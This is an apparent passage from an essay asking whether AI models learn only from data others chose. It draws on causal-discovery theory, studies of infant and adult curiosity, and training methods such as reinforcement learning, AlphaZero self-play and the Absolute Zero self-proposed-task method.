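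Passive data often don't reveal causes, but they can sometimes show the direction of causes when there are more than two variables. Suppose rain and a sprinkler both wet a lawn and are unrelated to each other. If the lawn is wet one morning and it didn't rain overnight, the sprinkler must have run. Two causes that are unrelated overall become related when we look only at cases with the same effect, and this pattern shows which variable is the effect.

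Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012) worked out how many experiments it takes to find every causal link among *N* variables in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*. An experimenter needs at most *N* − 1 experiments if she randomises one variable at a time, but at most about log₂(*N*) + 1 if she can randomise any number at once. For eight variables the maximum falls from 7 to 4, and for a thousand it falls from 999 to 10.

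She gets this saving by randomising half of the variables and seeing which of the others respond, then splitting each half in two and repeating until she has randomised one member of every pair without the other. If randomising one member has no effect on the other, the influence may run the opposite way or there may be no link. To tell which, she may need a last round in which she only observes. The figures assume no hidden common causes, no feedback loops, no bias in which cases she sees, and enough data from each experiment to show exactly which variables are statistically related. They are worst cases, and prior knowledge can lower them.

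One of their results that matters for the debate about AI is that, in the worst case, an experimenter who chooses each single-variable experiment in light of the last still needs at least *N* − 1 of them, and a schedule fixed in advance does as well. The experimenter needs the results of interventions, but somebody else could have carried them out. If a neighbour switches lamp X on ten times and reports what happened to Y, the report is as useful as doing the experiment oneself, provided it mentions that the neighbour switched X on. A list of which lamps were on, without that information, might be useless.

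Acting can also expose a learner to conditions it would seldom meet by waiting. *Online Identification of IT Systems through Active Causal Learning* (2025) compared passive and active ways of modelling a computer system. Passively collected data covered only a limited part of the system's possible operating conditions, and the models built from them kept a high error. When an algorithm chose interventions across the whole range of conditions, the error fell steadily. In a second test, the system changed partway through, which raised the error only temporarily.

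### The argument that understanding requires action

In *Generating meaning*, Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues (2024) argue that genuine understanding requires testing a model through action, and that the passive models of generative AI don't do this. They observe that brains and generative AI systems both contain generative models, which predict what input will come next. But an animal's model has to guide the actions that keep the animal alive, so it must capture how those actions change what the animal senses. The animal can therefore keep testing its model as it acts. If a squirrel expects a branch to hold and the branch bends, the squirrel finds out at once that its prediction was wrong.

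*Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from part of the same group, develops the argument with the request "pass me the cup, but be careful as it is fragile". People learn the word "fragile" after handling things that break, so the word attaches to something they already know. Engineers build many current robots in the opposite order, starting with a language model and then adding vision and movement. The paper also describes how animals distinguish changes they caused from changes that merely happened. When the brain sends a command to the muscles, it also sends a copy to the senses, which lets it discount the expected result. A learner needs to make the same distinction with the lamps, because Y being on means something different when the learner itself has switched X on.

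In *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, Rafiee and Sutton (2026) make a similar point with a borrowed example about traffic lights. A system that has watched enough video may predict perfectly that red will follow yellow. But they argue that if the light breaks down, or someone needs to stop the traffic, the system has no way to respond, because it has learned to predict the sequence but not how to change it.

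This argument is convincing for a system that has only ever watched traffic lights, but less so for one that has also read about crossing buttons, repair crews and power cuts. It combines two claims, that understanding causes requires evidence from interventions and that the interventions must be the learner's own. The lamp example supports only the first. Probably the best reason to insist on the second is that a learner's own interventions can target its own mistakes. If a reader has a false belief that no author thought of, there may be no published experiment that would expose it, but acting on the belief might expose it within seconds. This makes a learner's own tests very useful, but it doesn't show that understanding is impossible without them. Pezzulo and colleagues are also more cautious in the 2026 paper than in its predecessor. They now say it is unclear whether mainly passive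 training will run into fundamental limits, and that active and passive learners might arrive at similar representations of some things, such as space.

An early reply from within the same theoretical tradition was that language models are not entirely passive. *Predictive Minds* (Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov, 2023) points out that people publish what a model writes, follow its advice and feed its output into other software, and that some of the results end up in the text that trains later models. The paper concludes that a model differs from an animal mainly in how slowly the consequences of its actions return to it, since in 2023 companies trained a new generation only about once a year. The model does have some influence over its future data, but that doesn't mean it can test what it writes. If a chatbot's bad recipe appears on a website and a later model trains on it, nothing in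 the process checks whether the recipe works or shows the later model that its predecessor wrote it.

### Learning to experiment from other people's experiments

A more powerful reply is that human writing describes many interventions. Scientific papers report experiments, and programmers post accounts of what they changed and what happened next. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, argue that such results are still evidence from interventions when a machine reads them, just as they are when a person does. They are disputing a claim by Judea Pearl, a founder of modern research on causal inference, that a system which only optimises some property of observed data is limited to associations, whatever that property is.

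They first argued that a learner could in principle learn to experiment by studying records of someone else's experiments. Suppose the records show an expert facing one unfamiliar system after another. Each time, the expert sets every variable in turn, notes the results, and then uses them to reach a goal. The learner can copy the experiments because they follow a fixed routine. If it carries out that routine on a new system, it will have all the information needed to work out the causes there, even if the system is unlike any in the records. It could then, in principle, act well. Whether a real network would generalise in this way or merely memorise has to be tested.

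Lampinen and colleagues built artificial systems of five variables, A to E, with new causal links in every episode. An agent could intervene for five steps, and then received an instruction to make one variable as high as possible. During training the agent never acted, and only learned to predict what an expert program had done. D had no effect on E, directly or indirectly, in any training episode. In the test episodes D strongly affected E, and the agent had to discover this for itself and use it to raise E.

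The agent achieved close to the best possible reward. To check whether it could be doing something simpler, Lampinen and colleagues compared its choices with four cruder strategies. Two used only correlations, and the other two picked whichever earlier intervention had given the highest value or the biggest change. The agent's choices matched the expert's strategy significantly better than any of these. In further tests it had to intervene, since watching the new system wasn't enough.

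In another version, only five of the ten variables mattered in each episode, and a cue told the agent which five. The expert had experimented only on those five. When the agent encountered combinations of relevant variables not seen in training, it tested each relevant variable once and left the others alone.

The next task was harder because the agent saw only the pixels of an image. It earned a reward for picking up the odd one out among several objects, but the relevant feature could be colour, shape or texture, and nothing in the image showed which. In the practice trials, the agent could transform an object to make it unique in one feature, pick it up, and see whether a reward followed. In the final trial, it had to choose without transforming anything. The agent learned to do this from recorded episodes and also coped with new combinations of features. Agents learned and generalised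 considerably more readily when they were also trained to predict short explanations, such as a sentence saying that shape was the relevant feature.

Finally, they gave a text version of this task to Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights that had been trained only to predict text. The prompt contained four worked examples in which the relevant feature was always one of the same two, say colour or shape, and the test was about the third. Chinchilla succeeded, but only when the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning. It also had the help of choosing from a list of options instead of inventing experiments, and of prompt examples that the researchers had selected because they worked well on the two familiar features.

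These results are direct evidence, at least for small problems, that a model trained on data others chose can later seek out new experience. The agents were trained about as passively as possible, but they then gathered evidence that was in none of their training data and used it correctly.

Lampinen and colleagues don't show that all passive data is enough. They mention earlier work by Kosoy and others in which imitation performed poorly on a related causal task, and a more elaborate method did somewhat better only when forced to explore. Lampinen and colleagues' own agents did better when they could train on a wider variety of causal systems, and they always had a near-perfect expert to copy.

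Later research has treated reading and experimenting as complementary. *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) starts with a small language model that has already learned from text and trains it further to choose interventions. At each step, the model receives a list of the current estimation error for each variable and a summary of recent experiments, then proposes four interventions, such as setting a certain variable to 1.3. The design is based on the idea that a human experimenter also starts with expectations from reading, while a network trained from scratch would have to build all of them by trial and error. The model also receives a diagram of which variables affect which, so it doesn't have to discover the direction of the links, as the lamp-watcher did, and can use its experiments to determine how each influence works.

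*Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (2026) separates the effect of choosing evidence from the effect of the evidence itself. Some people, the explorers, freely tested objects to find out which ones set off a machine and by what rule. Each explorer had a passive partner who saw the same tests and results. Another group proposed their own tests but saw the results of someone else's, to check whether planning alone helped. Several language models also did the task, choosing their own tests. An ideal reasoner would learn equally well as explorer or partner, because the evidence is identical. If explorers do better, it must be because real minds make better use of evidence that answers a question they had at the time.

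### What reading does not supply

Lampinen and colleagues expect models that also train through interaction to develop more reliable strategies than models that only learn passively, partly because an expert's record seldom shows how to recover from mistakes the expert never makes. For example, a learner driver who had only watched perfect driving would never have seen how to correct a car that drifts towards the verge.

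Records can also mislead a learner when they omit something the expert knew. Suppose a doctor examines her patients and then prescribes the right drug, but her notes contain only the prescriptions. A system that imitates the notes will learn to prescribe confidently without examining anyone. Pedro Ortega and colleagues, whom Lampinen and colleagues cite, concluded that expert demonstrations alone are not in general enough to train a system to stand in for the expert. The expert in the five-variable task avoided this problem because it started each episode knowing no more than the agent, and the record included every step it took to learn more. Some published writing also records the search, such as a programmer's account of tracking down a fault, but a finished program usually shows only the result.

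Other facts aren't recorded anywhere because they are local or new. Someone can learn from a manual how to trace an electrical fault, but not which wire came loose in a particular car this morning. The agents in the five-variable task had the same problem because each episode had its own causal links. A language model can learn such a fact only if it can check for itself or someone tells it the result. Lampinen's results likewise hold only for a system that can intervene when it is in use.

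Their experiments don't show why the agents intervened. An agent that copies the expert's habit of testing every variable gathers the same information as one that has worked out which test would be most informative. Similarly, a chatbot may ask for a printer's model number only because helpdesk staff usually do. Even in the ten-variable version, a cue marked the variables worth testing. An agent would show more clearly that it was acting in order to learn if it chose the experiment with the highest expected information gain when no demonstration contained that experiment and no cue suggested it.

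## How far people choose their own experience

Few people would deny Premise 2, that people can seek out new experience, but it doesn't specify how much of their knowledge comes from seeking or how well they seek. These details matter when judging machines, because it is easy to compare a real chatbot with an imaginary person who investigates everything for herself.

### Walking and riding

Richard Held and Alan Hein ran the best-known experiment on active and passive learning in 1963. They raised kittens in the dark and put them in pairs into a lit carousel. One kitten walked while the other rode in a carriage that moved as the walker moved, so both saw roughly the same things. Pairs spent three hours a day in the carousel, for a total of 9 to 63 hours in the main group. Held and Hein then tested the kittens on a visual cliff, which looks like a small step down on one side and a steep drop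 on the other. The walkers could tell the two sides apart, but the riders showed no sign of doing so.

*Rediscovering Richard Held* (Bermejo, Hüg and Di Paolo, 2020) describes a follow-up in which kittens saw with one eye while walking and with the other while riding. They passed the test only with the eye they had used while walking, so riding had not simply made them timid. Held's team also found that people wearing prisms that shifted their view to one side learned to correct for the shift if they walked around, but not if an experimenter pushed them in a wheelchair. Steering the wheelchair themselves didn't help either, which suggests that people need to practice the particular action they are trying to get right.

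Other researchers had trouble replicating the kitten result. One team suspected that the riders had been paying less attention, so it gave some riders toy racing cars to watch and let others drive their cart by lifting their heads. The kittens that paid more attention to their surroundings could later judge depth even though they hadn't walked, but less attentive kittens with similar exposure to light could not. *Where Is the Action in Perception?* reports another objection, that the riders may have seen perfectly well but had not yet learned to connect what they saw with how to move.

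So walking may have mattered mainly because it kept the kittens attentive. A walking kitten influenced what it saw, but nothing suggests that it walked in order to find something out.

### What infants look at and pick up

Babies of seven or eight months have little control over where they go, but they can look away. In *The Goldilocks Effect*, Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin (2012) used this to measure what holds babies' attention. They showed 42 infants animations in which a screen repeatedly rose to reveal either a toy or an empty space. Some toys appeared nearly every time and others only occasionally. An animation stopped when the infant looked away for more than a second.

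A simple statistical model estimated how surprising each event was. If the toy had appeared *k* times in *n* reveals, the model gave it a probability of (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2) of appearing next time. After four appearances in four reveals, a fifth has a probability of 5/6 and carries 0.26 bits of surprise, while an empty space carries 2.58 bits. Infants were least likely to look away from events of about 1.25 bits, or a probability of about 0.42. They tended to lose interest when events were very predictable or very surprising.

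The effect was small and barely reached statistical significance. An event one standard deviation more or less surprising than average raised the chance of looking away by about 5%. In a second experiment, with 30 infants and three boxes that each had its own toy, the figure was 43%, using a version of the model that took account of which toy had appeared last. The preferred level also isn't fixed. According to *Edge structure influences infants’ and toddlers’ engagement with natural scenes*, several studies have found that the upper limit on how complex infants like pictures to be rises with age.

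Looking away is a weak way to choose data, since the infants couldn't choose what appeared. Older infants can do more. In *Observing the unexpected enhances infants' learning and exploration*, Stahl and Feigenson (2015) showed 110 eleven-month-olds either an event that seemed to break the laws of physics, such as a toy passing through a wall, or a nearly identical event that didn't. The infants learned more about an object that had seemed to do something impossible, and they explored it more. When they could choose between that object and a new one, they mostly explored the one that had just surprised them, as Perez and Feigenson (2022) recount.

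How the infants explored the car depended on what they had seen it do. According to Smithsonian Magazine, infants who had seen it pass through a wall banged it, and those who had seen it roll over a gap without falling picked it up and dropped it. Stahl called this hypothesis testing.

*Telling Apart Motor Noise and Exploratory Behavior, in Early Development* offers a more modest explanation. A surprise might simply make infants do more of everything to an object, just as unexpected changes make rats choose more randomly. Some actions would be more informative than others, and the infants would gradually come to favour them. But if this fully explained what infants do at eleven months, both kinds of event should have led to more banging and more dropping. The infants seem to have matched the action to the surprise, though they may have learned which action to use through months of such trial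 and error.

### Adults who follow their own progress

In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021) studied what people do with more freedom by giving 382 adults an online game about four families of monsters. On each turn, players chose a family, saw one of its members and guessed which of two foods it liked. In the first family, only one feature varied, and it determined which food the monster liked. In the second, one feature mattered and another was a distraction, and in the third, players had to combine two features. The fourth family's tastes were random, so nobody could learn them. After 15 practice rounds with each family, everyone had 250 free choices, and they earned a dollar regardless of how well they did.

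Ten and colleagues told 196 of the players to learn as much as they could about all four families and said there would be a test. These players spent 37% of their time on the random family, which had nothing to teach them. The other 186 could choose freely and spent 33% of their time on the easiest family, but 52 of them mastered all three learnable families without being asked, compared with 88 of those told to learn.

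The researchers then tried to predict each player's choices from a score for each family:

*U* = *w*₁ × PC + *w*₂ × LP

PC is the proportion of correct guesses in the last 15 rounds with that family. LP, for learning progress, is the change in that proportion between the earlier and later parts of those rounds. The weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ describe how much the player cares about each. A player who goes from 50% correct to 90% has an LP of 0.4. Her LP is about zero for a family she mastered long ago and for the random family, where she stays near 50%. Following learning progress therefore keeps a learner away from what she already knows and what she can't learn.

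The two measures together predicted choices better than either did alone for more than 70% of players in each group. Among players who mainly followed their progress, 64% mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35% of those who mainly sought out families they got wrong. Ten and colleagues didn't assign players to these strategies, so part of the difference may come from the kind of person who uses each one.

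Other evidence suggests that people start choosing their own experience early. Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty*, watched 102 four-year-olds play a touchscreen game of hide-and-seek. The children preferred characters that were newer to them or offered more learning progress, and those more interested in progress also learned better. But people differ widely in how much they explore, so human behavior doesn't provide a single standard for machines to meet.

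### Choosing data and receiving someone else's

People choose what to learn about, but this doesn't prove that choosing helps them. In *Is it better to select or to receive?*, Markant and Gureckis (2014) tested whether it does, using a task in which people learned to sort things into categories. They gave the choosers passive partners, as *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* did with its explorers.

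If people learn better when they choose their own examples, the obvious explanation is that choosing keeps them alert and interested. Markant and Gureckis proposed another explanation, which is that people choose examples that test their own current guess, and someone else may have a different guess. For example, two friends might be trying to work out which mushrooms an expert will call edible. One suspects that cap size matters, so she picks up a large brown mushroom and a small brown one. Her friend thinks colour matters, so he learns very little from two brown mushrooms.

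Research has found that performance depended on whether people had chosen the examples, but also on the structure of the problem. MacDonald and Frank (2016) replicated the advantage for people who chose their own examples. In their review *Self-Directed Learning*, Gureckis and Markant (2012) warned that researchers understood little about why this advantage occurs or how far it extends. Still, the experiments suggest that people often learn most from their own questions.

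### When people search badly

People can also ask questions that are unlikely to correct them. In one well-known psychology puzzle, a player is told that the numbers 2, 4, 6 obey a rule, and tries to discover it by proposing other sets of three and hearing whether they obey it too. A player who suspects "even numbers going up by two" may try 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24. The answer is yes each time, and she becomes more confident. But the rule might be "any three numbers in increasing order", in which case 1, 2, 3 would also have got a yes and shown her that her guess was wrong.

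People don't only look for confirmation. In *Self-directed learning favors local, rather than global, uncertainty*, Markant, Settles and Gureckis found that people prefer questions that decide between two possibilities at a time. If an object is equally likely to belong to category A or B, learning its category gives 1 bit of information. If it is equally likely to belong to A, B or C, the answer gives 1.58 bits, yet people tend to ask about the first object. This isn't the most efficient strategy, but it does test a favoured idea against a rival.

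Being able to choose also lets people give up on something too early. If a restaurant serves a good dinner four nights out of five, one first-time customer in five gets a bad dinner. If those customers never go back, they will go on thinking the restaurant is bad, because they won't get the evidence that would change their minds. People who overrate a bad restaurant after one lucky dinner will return and find out it is bad. Someone whose employer sent him to the first restaurant every week would end up with a more accurate opinion of it than many of the people who chose for themselves.

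People sometimes prefer not to know something very important to them. A woman whose father died of an incurable inherited disease may have a 50% chance of having inherited it, so a test would give her one bit of information. She may still refuse the test, and may be right to, if the result could spoil years of good health and she could do nothing about it. Her refusal is a choice about what to experience, so it is hardly a sign that she lacks agency.

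Circumstances limit people too. A girl who wonders what lives at the bottom of the sea can't go and look. She needs a book or a film, somebody to pay for it, and enough schooling to follow it. Her teachers may decide which book she gets. Most of what anyone knows about other continents, past centuries or their own birth comes from what other people have told them. The players in the monster game had unusual freedom, but they still chose among four families that researchers had designed.

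### Trying things and copying people

In his interview with Patel, Sutton denied that children start by imitating. He said that in their first six months they wave their hands and move their eyes, and nobody shows them how. Even when a baby wants to copy a sound, he said, she has no example of what to do with her tongue. He claimed that psychologists recognise basic animal processes for prediction and for trial and error, but none for imitation.

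Patel answered by citing Joseph Henrich, who studies how cultures evolve. As Patel summarised it, hunting seals in the Arctic takes many steps, from making bait to preparing the meat so that it doesn't poison anyone, and nobody could work them all out alone. Over many generations a culture finds a method that works, and young hunters have to copy their elders before they can improve on it. Sutton accepted this account but considered such copying "a small thing on top of" trial and error and prediction, which people share with other animals.

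Evidence from the first months of life partly supports Sutton. *The Integration of Body Movement and Attention in Young Infants* reports that at one and three months, spontaneous shifts of gaze follow sudden changes in the infant's body movement within seconds. These infants don't seem to be copying anyone, but they may not be looking around in order to learn either. If a burst of movement helps trigger the shift in gaze, what they see next may be mostly accidental.

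Language is much harder for Sutton to explain. A child in Lyon grows up speaking French and one in Osaka Japanese, and babbling alone wouldn't teach either of them what the people nearby call a dog. The child has to get the word from those people, then learn by trying how to make the sound. Sutton is right that other people don't supply the muscle movements, but they do supply the sound to aim for and show the child when it is right. His phrase "nothing like imitation" is therefore too strong, but so is Patel's suggestion that children learn by imitation from the start.

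Copying and exploring may also help each other. *Observational Learning and Generalization in Infant Grasps of Novel Tools* suggests that infants may watch an adult more closely if she does something unexpected, such as holding a spoon by the wrong end. Surprise would then help determine whom infants copy as well as which toys they explore.

Whether copying is a small part of human learning depends on what one wants to explain. Sutton thought that understanding a squirrel would take us most of the way to understanding human intelligence. Patel wanted to know how people can do things that other animals can't, such as get to the moon. Patel's question is usually more relevant to comparing people with machines, because the abilities in dispute are ones like mathematics and programming, which people learn largely from material that others have prepared.

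The seal hunter still differs from a language model in pretraining. He learns from other people's experience, but then he goes out on the ice and sees whether the method works for him.

### People who can hardly seek anything

Some people have almost no chance to look for new experience. A prisoner in solitary confinement may have no window, books or visitors. He might tap on the wall to find out whether anyone answers, but after a few days of silence even that would teach him little. Yet few people would say that he is no longer an agent.

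The prisoner's case shows that an agent doesn't have to be seeking experience all the time, but not that an agent could lack the capacity to seek it. The guards took away his opportunities, but he still has the capacity and would look around if they opened the door. His case is therefore consistent with premise 3.

Locked-in syndrome is a harder case, because the obstacle is in the person's own body. Someone with this condition is conscious but cannot speak, and can usually move only their eyes. The French editor Jean-Dominique Bauby dictated a book by blinking as an assistant recited the alphabet. A person who can do that can also ask questions, slowly, and so can still seek new experience.

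If the eyes stop moving as well, the patient cannot act outwardly without help. A brain-computer interface, which turns brain activity into commands for a machine, can restore some of this ability. Bermejo and colleagues mention locked-in patients learning to use such a device as an example of active learning with hardly any visible movement. A patient might imagine moving a hand, see what the cursor does, and try something slightly different. Without the device, he could still choose which of two conversations to listen to, which is an action if directing attention counts as one.

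A completely paralysed but conscious patient is unable to seek experience in the sense that nothing he decides will move his body. In another sense he is able, because he still has the curiosity, knowledge and judgement that seeking requires, and lacks only a way to act on them. If premise 3 requires that an agent can act on its decisions, his case is a strong counterexample, at least for anyone who thinks he is still an agent, but it doesn't refute the premise if curiosity, knowledge and judgement are enough.

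To show that even the second kind of ability is unnecessary, we would need someone who lacked it and was still an agent. A man whose brain injury has removed all desire to find anything out might still eat when he is hungry and put on a coat when he is cold. On the beliefs-and-desires account he would be an agent, since he acts for reasons. But he would have to look for the coat, and that is a way of finding something out. People so often have to find things out to get things done that it is hard to describe a convincing case of someone who does one without the other.

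One might also object that the prisoner and the patient had explored for years before they lost the chance, and that they could not have become agents otherwise. Bermejo and colleagues distinguish what is causally necessary for something from what is part of the thing itself. Early exploration might be necessary for agency to develop without being part of agency. The kitten experiment doesn't show whether it is necessary. The kittens that rode first could still learn to guide their paws by sight once they were allowed to walk, though they took considerably longer. A delay in one skill is very different from a failure to become an agent, and it would be unethical to run a more drastic version of the experiment on children.

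Like the prisoner, a chatbot without tools has very few opportunities to find things out. But we know from the prisoner's past that he would explore if he could. To learn whether the chatbot would too, we have to give it tools and see what it does. It would then be fair to compare it with ordinary adults who are free to choose. In the monster game, such adults spent a third of their time on the easiest family.

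## Finding out where a model's training data come from

Premise 1 was that a trained model learns only from data that others selected. Before checking it, we have to settle what "the model" refers to, because on some readings the people who select the data are part of the system.

### Where the system ends

Suppose a company connects a released language model to a web browser. The weights alone are a file of numbers, which doesn't choose anything, so premise 1 can only be a claim about their history when applied to them.

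The model together with its browser chooses some of what it reads. If using new information within a task counts as learning, premise 1 is false for this combined system. If only a change to the weights counts, the browser doesn't affect whether premise 1 is true.

The model in training is different again, because in reinforcement learning its own attempts at a problem become part of the data.

We could also count the whole company, including its engineers and all its models, as the system. The people who choose the data are then part of the system, and "others" means only outsiders, such as people who write web pages. This system is an active learner, since it runs experiments, finds out where its models are weak and gathers data to improve them. But the engineers might be doing all the choosing, so the fact that the company seeks out new data doesn't show that its models do.

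For premise 1, the fairest boundary to draw is usually around the model in training, because that is when the weights change. The wider boundary matters once models do some of the company's research. With either boundary, we can ask of any piece of training data who chose the question, who produced the answer and who judged it.

### Text and demonstrations

In pretraining, the question is the text so far and the answer is the next token, both written by the document's author. The model's prediction is scored with the penalty −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave that token. Engineers chose which documents to include.

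Developers collect training documents in bulk. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* lists the company's data sources as web crawling, its own products, licensing, human annotation and internal generation. The crawler collects public web pages, follows site owners' instructions about whether it may copy them, and stays out of anything that requires a password. The training data therefore depend partly on what strangers chose to publish and allowed to be copied. Earlier models may have written some of the data from products and internal generation, so "human text" is only roughly accurate. The model being trained still has no influence over any of the data.

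Most of a model's ability may also come from pretraining. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* argues that pretraining creates the abilities and that later stages mainly draw them out. It reports that the average penalty per token, on text the models had not trained on, was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and below 0.8 for recent models. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability a model gave to the correct token rose from about 37% to about 45%. Over the same period the models acquired new skills, most recently in mathematics and cybersecurity. But OpenAI also developed its later training methods in those years, so we can't tell from the falling penalty alone which stage produced the skills. If OpenAI is right, premise 1 is roughly true of where most of a model's abilities come from, even when the later stages use data the model made itself.

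After pretraining, companies train the model to imitate good answers. Someone writes a question, an expert writes out the reasoning and the answer, and the training program adjusts the model's weights to make that answer more probable. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Absolute Zero* that the "expert" can also be a stronger AI model, but that the best models have no stronger model to copy and it is hard to get enough human experts. The model has no more influence over these demonstrations, whoever writes them, than it had over the web pages used in pretraining.

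### Answers that the model produces

Reinforcement learning changes who produces the answer. A comparison of what the two kinds of training try to achieve makes this exact. Let *D* be a fixed set of questions *x* with reference answers *a*, and let θ stand for the model's weights. Training by imitation minimises the error

*L*(θ) = −average of log *p*(*a* | *x*; θ), for (*x*, *a*) drawn from *D*

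where *p*(*a* | *x*; θ) is the probability that the model gives to the reference answer. Reinforcement learning on set tasks maximises the expected reward

*J*(θ) = average of *r*(*y*, *a*), for (*x*, *a*) drawn from *D* and *y* drawn from *p*(· | *x*; θ)

Here *y* is an answer that the model generates, and *r* is its reward, for example 1 if it matches *a* and 0 if it doesn't. In the formula for *L*, changing the weights changes the probabilities but not the examples. In the formula for *J*, the model generates *y*, so changing the weights also changes the data for the next round of training.

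Suppose a model has a 5% chance of solving a certain geometry problem and makes 16 independent attempts. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.95¹⁶ ≈ 0.56

The training program therefore has a 56% chance of getting a successful solution to reinforce. If training raises the success rate to 20%, the next 16 attempts have a 97% chance of including a success, and about three will succeed on average. If the success rate is 0%, all the attempts fail, however many there are, and nothing shows which failures were more promising.

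What a model can learn this way therefore depends on what it can already do, and its initial 5% success rate usually comes from pretraining on other people's writing. That fits OpenAI's view that the later stages draw out existing abilities. But a model that practises on easier problems may reach that rate on a problem it could never solve before, and then learn from that one too.

People still write the questions in this kind of training, and they often judge the answers too. Silver and Sutton distinguish two ways people can judge. If an expert rates a cake recipe after reading it, the rating reflects what the expert expects. If someone bakes the cake, eats it and reports that it was delicious, the report describes what happened, which may surprise the expert. Silver and Sutton argue that a system trained on experts' expectations can't discover a strategy that the experts underrate.

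### Games against oneself

A program can also generate its own questions, and the best-known examples come from board games. AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned from records of human games. Its successor AlphaGo Zero, introduced in 2017, used no human games. It began with the rules and random moves, played against itself and trained on the results. AlphaZero then applied the method to chess and the Japanese game shogi as well as Go.

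In self-play, a program reaches each training position through its own earlier moves and chooses the next move, and the rules of the game determine who wins. It plays against a copy of itself, so its opponent is always about as strong as it is. Under the usual scoring rules for Go, one side wins every game, so even two copies playing at random produce a win to learn from. As the program improves, it reaches positions that would not come up between beginners.

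Nobody selected those games, so premise 1 is false of AlphaZero, although people chose chess and programmed its rules. According to Silver and Sutton, AlphaZero also found fundamentally new strategies for chess and Go that changed how people play.

Sutton told Sequoia Capital that he felt vindicated by DeepMind's Go programs, but that the result could have gone either way because prior knowledge can help. He said games suit this method because the program is given the effect of every legal move and doesn't have to discover it, as a person in a new job would. Silver and Sutton concede that systems of this kind mastered closed problems with exact rewards but didn't progress to open-ended ones.

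### Tasks that the model sets itself

Absolute Zero applies a similar idea to language models. A single model acts as both the proposer, which invents tasks about short computer programs, and the solver, which attempts them. The proposer's prompt includes a few tasks it invented earlier and an instruction to make something different.

Each task involves a program, an input and an output, with one of them missing. For example, a program might remove duplicates from a list and sort what is left. The solver may have to predict that the input 3, 1, 3 gives the output 1, 3, find an input that gives the output 1, 3, or write the program from the input and output. Running the program in Python checks that the task works and that the solver's answer is correct.

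The solver gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer. The proposer's reward depends on *s*, the share of the solver's attempts that succeed:

*r* = 0 if *s* = 0 or *s* = 1; otherwise *r* = 1 − *s*

If the solver succeeds in four of eight attempts, the proposer gets a reward of 0.5. It gets 0.125 if the solver succeeds seven times, and nothing if the solver always succeeds or always fails. The highest reward, 0.875, is for tasks that the solver manages only once in eight attempts, although Zhao and colleagues describe the aim as moderate difficulty. Much harder tasks usually bring no reward, because the solver is likely to fail every attempt. If its real success rate is 5%, for example, it will fail all eight about two-thirds of the time.

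Zhao and colleagues want to reward the proposer for how much the model would improve by practising a task, and they use the success rate as a proxy. The success rate can be a poor measure of that improvement, as it was for the monsters whose tastes were random. If a program's output depended on a coin toss, the solver would be right half the time and the proposer would keep receiving a reward of 0.5, although there was nothing to learn. The method therefore needs programs that give the same output every time.

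Zhao and colleagues started from 7-billion-weight versions of Qwen, a Chinese language model. Training on self-proposed programming tasks raised the average score on mathematics tests by 10.9 points for the general version and by 15.2 points for a version specialised in code. Specialist coding models trained with conventional reinforcement learning gained an average of only 0.65 points in mathematics. Across coding and mathematics, the new model beat the best previous models by 1.8 points. Those models had also learned by reinforcement without example solutions, but from tens of thousands of problems that people had selected.

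Premise 1 is therefore false of this stage too, and this case is more relevant than AlphaZero because the learner is a language model. The learner also meets the definition of an active learner, since training pushes the proposer towards tasks partly for what can be learned from them.

"Zero Data" in the paper's subtitle describes only the training that Zhao and colleagues added. Qwen had already been pretrained, and this affected the results. The coding version started 3.6 points behind the general one in mathematics and finished 0.7 points ahead, so its extra training on code seems to have helped it learn from its own tasks. Larger starting models also improved more, with coding models of 3, 7 and 14 billion weights gaining 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points overall. People also designed the three kinds of task and the reward. Because nobody picks the individual tasks, people have less chance to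 notice what the model is learning. A version built on Meta's Llama model occasionally produced reasoning that Zhao and colleagues found worrying, and they called for more work on safety.

### Learning mainly from experience

Silver and Sutton want to extend this kind of learning from games and programs to the real world. They predict that AI agents will eventually learn mostly from data they generate by interacting with their environment, and that there will be far more of this data than the human data companies use today.

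Their first reason is that developers have used, or soon will have used, most of the human data good enough to improve a strong model. Their second is that human data doesn't contain theorems nobody has proved or technologies nobody has invented. They also argue that a fixed program for producing artificial data won't help for long because the learner will outgrow it, whereas an agent's own attempts become more advanced as the agent does.

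One of their examples is a health agent connected to its user's wearable devices. It would follow the user's sleep, activity and diet for months and adjust its advice, whereas a chatbot that answers one question about insomnia gets no data on whether the user then slept. The agent's reward might depend on resting heart rate and hours of sleep instead of an expert's opinion of the advice. It could also learn to predict how a recommendation, such as joining a local gym, would affect the user's sleep, and correct its predictions when they were wrong.

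Silver and Sutton support the proposal with a thought experiment. An agent trained to reason like people 5,000 years ago might have explained the physical world in terms of spirits, and one trained to reason like people 300 years ago would have used Newton's physics. People moved beyond each way of thinking by making hypotheses and running experiments. Silver and Sutton conclude that an agent that never tests the ideas it inherits will only repeat them.

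But an agent can learn from experiments that other people did, as with the neighbour's report on the lamps. It needs to do its own experiments when it has to go beyond what anyone has found out, which is the case that interests Silver and Sutton most.

Under the proposal, some of the data would still come from people. Silver and Sutton remark in a footnote that a dog learns entirely from experience, and that some of this experience is of people. If a cooking assistant suggests a cake recipe and the user complains that the cake was too sweet, a person wrote the complaint, but the assistant's suggestion led to it. The complaint doesn't fit neatly into either of the groups in Premise 1, which are data that others selected and data that the model found for itself.

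Silver and Sutton also claimed in 2025 that progress from human data alone was slowing. OpenAI's falling penalties suggest that pretraining has continued to yield gains since then, though they don't show how much of the training text was written by people. For now, their essay is better evidence of what two leading researchers think companies should build than of where current models get most of their data.

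### Models that help to build their successors

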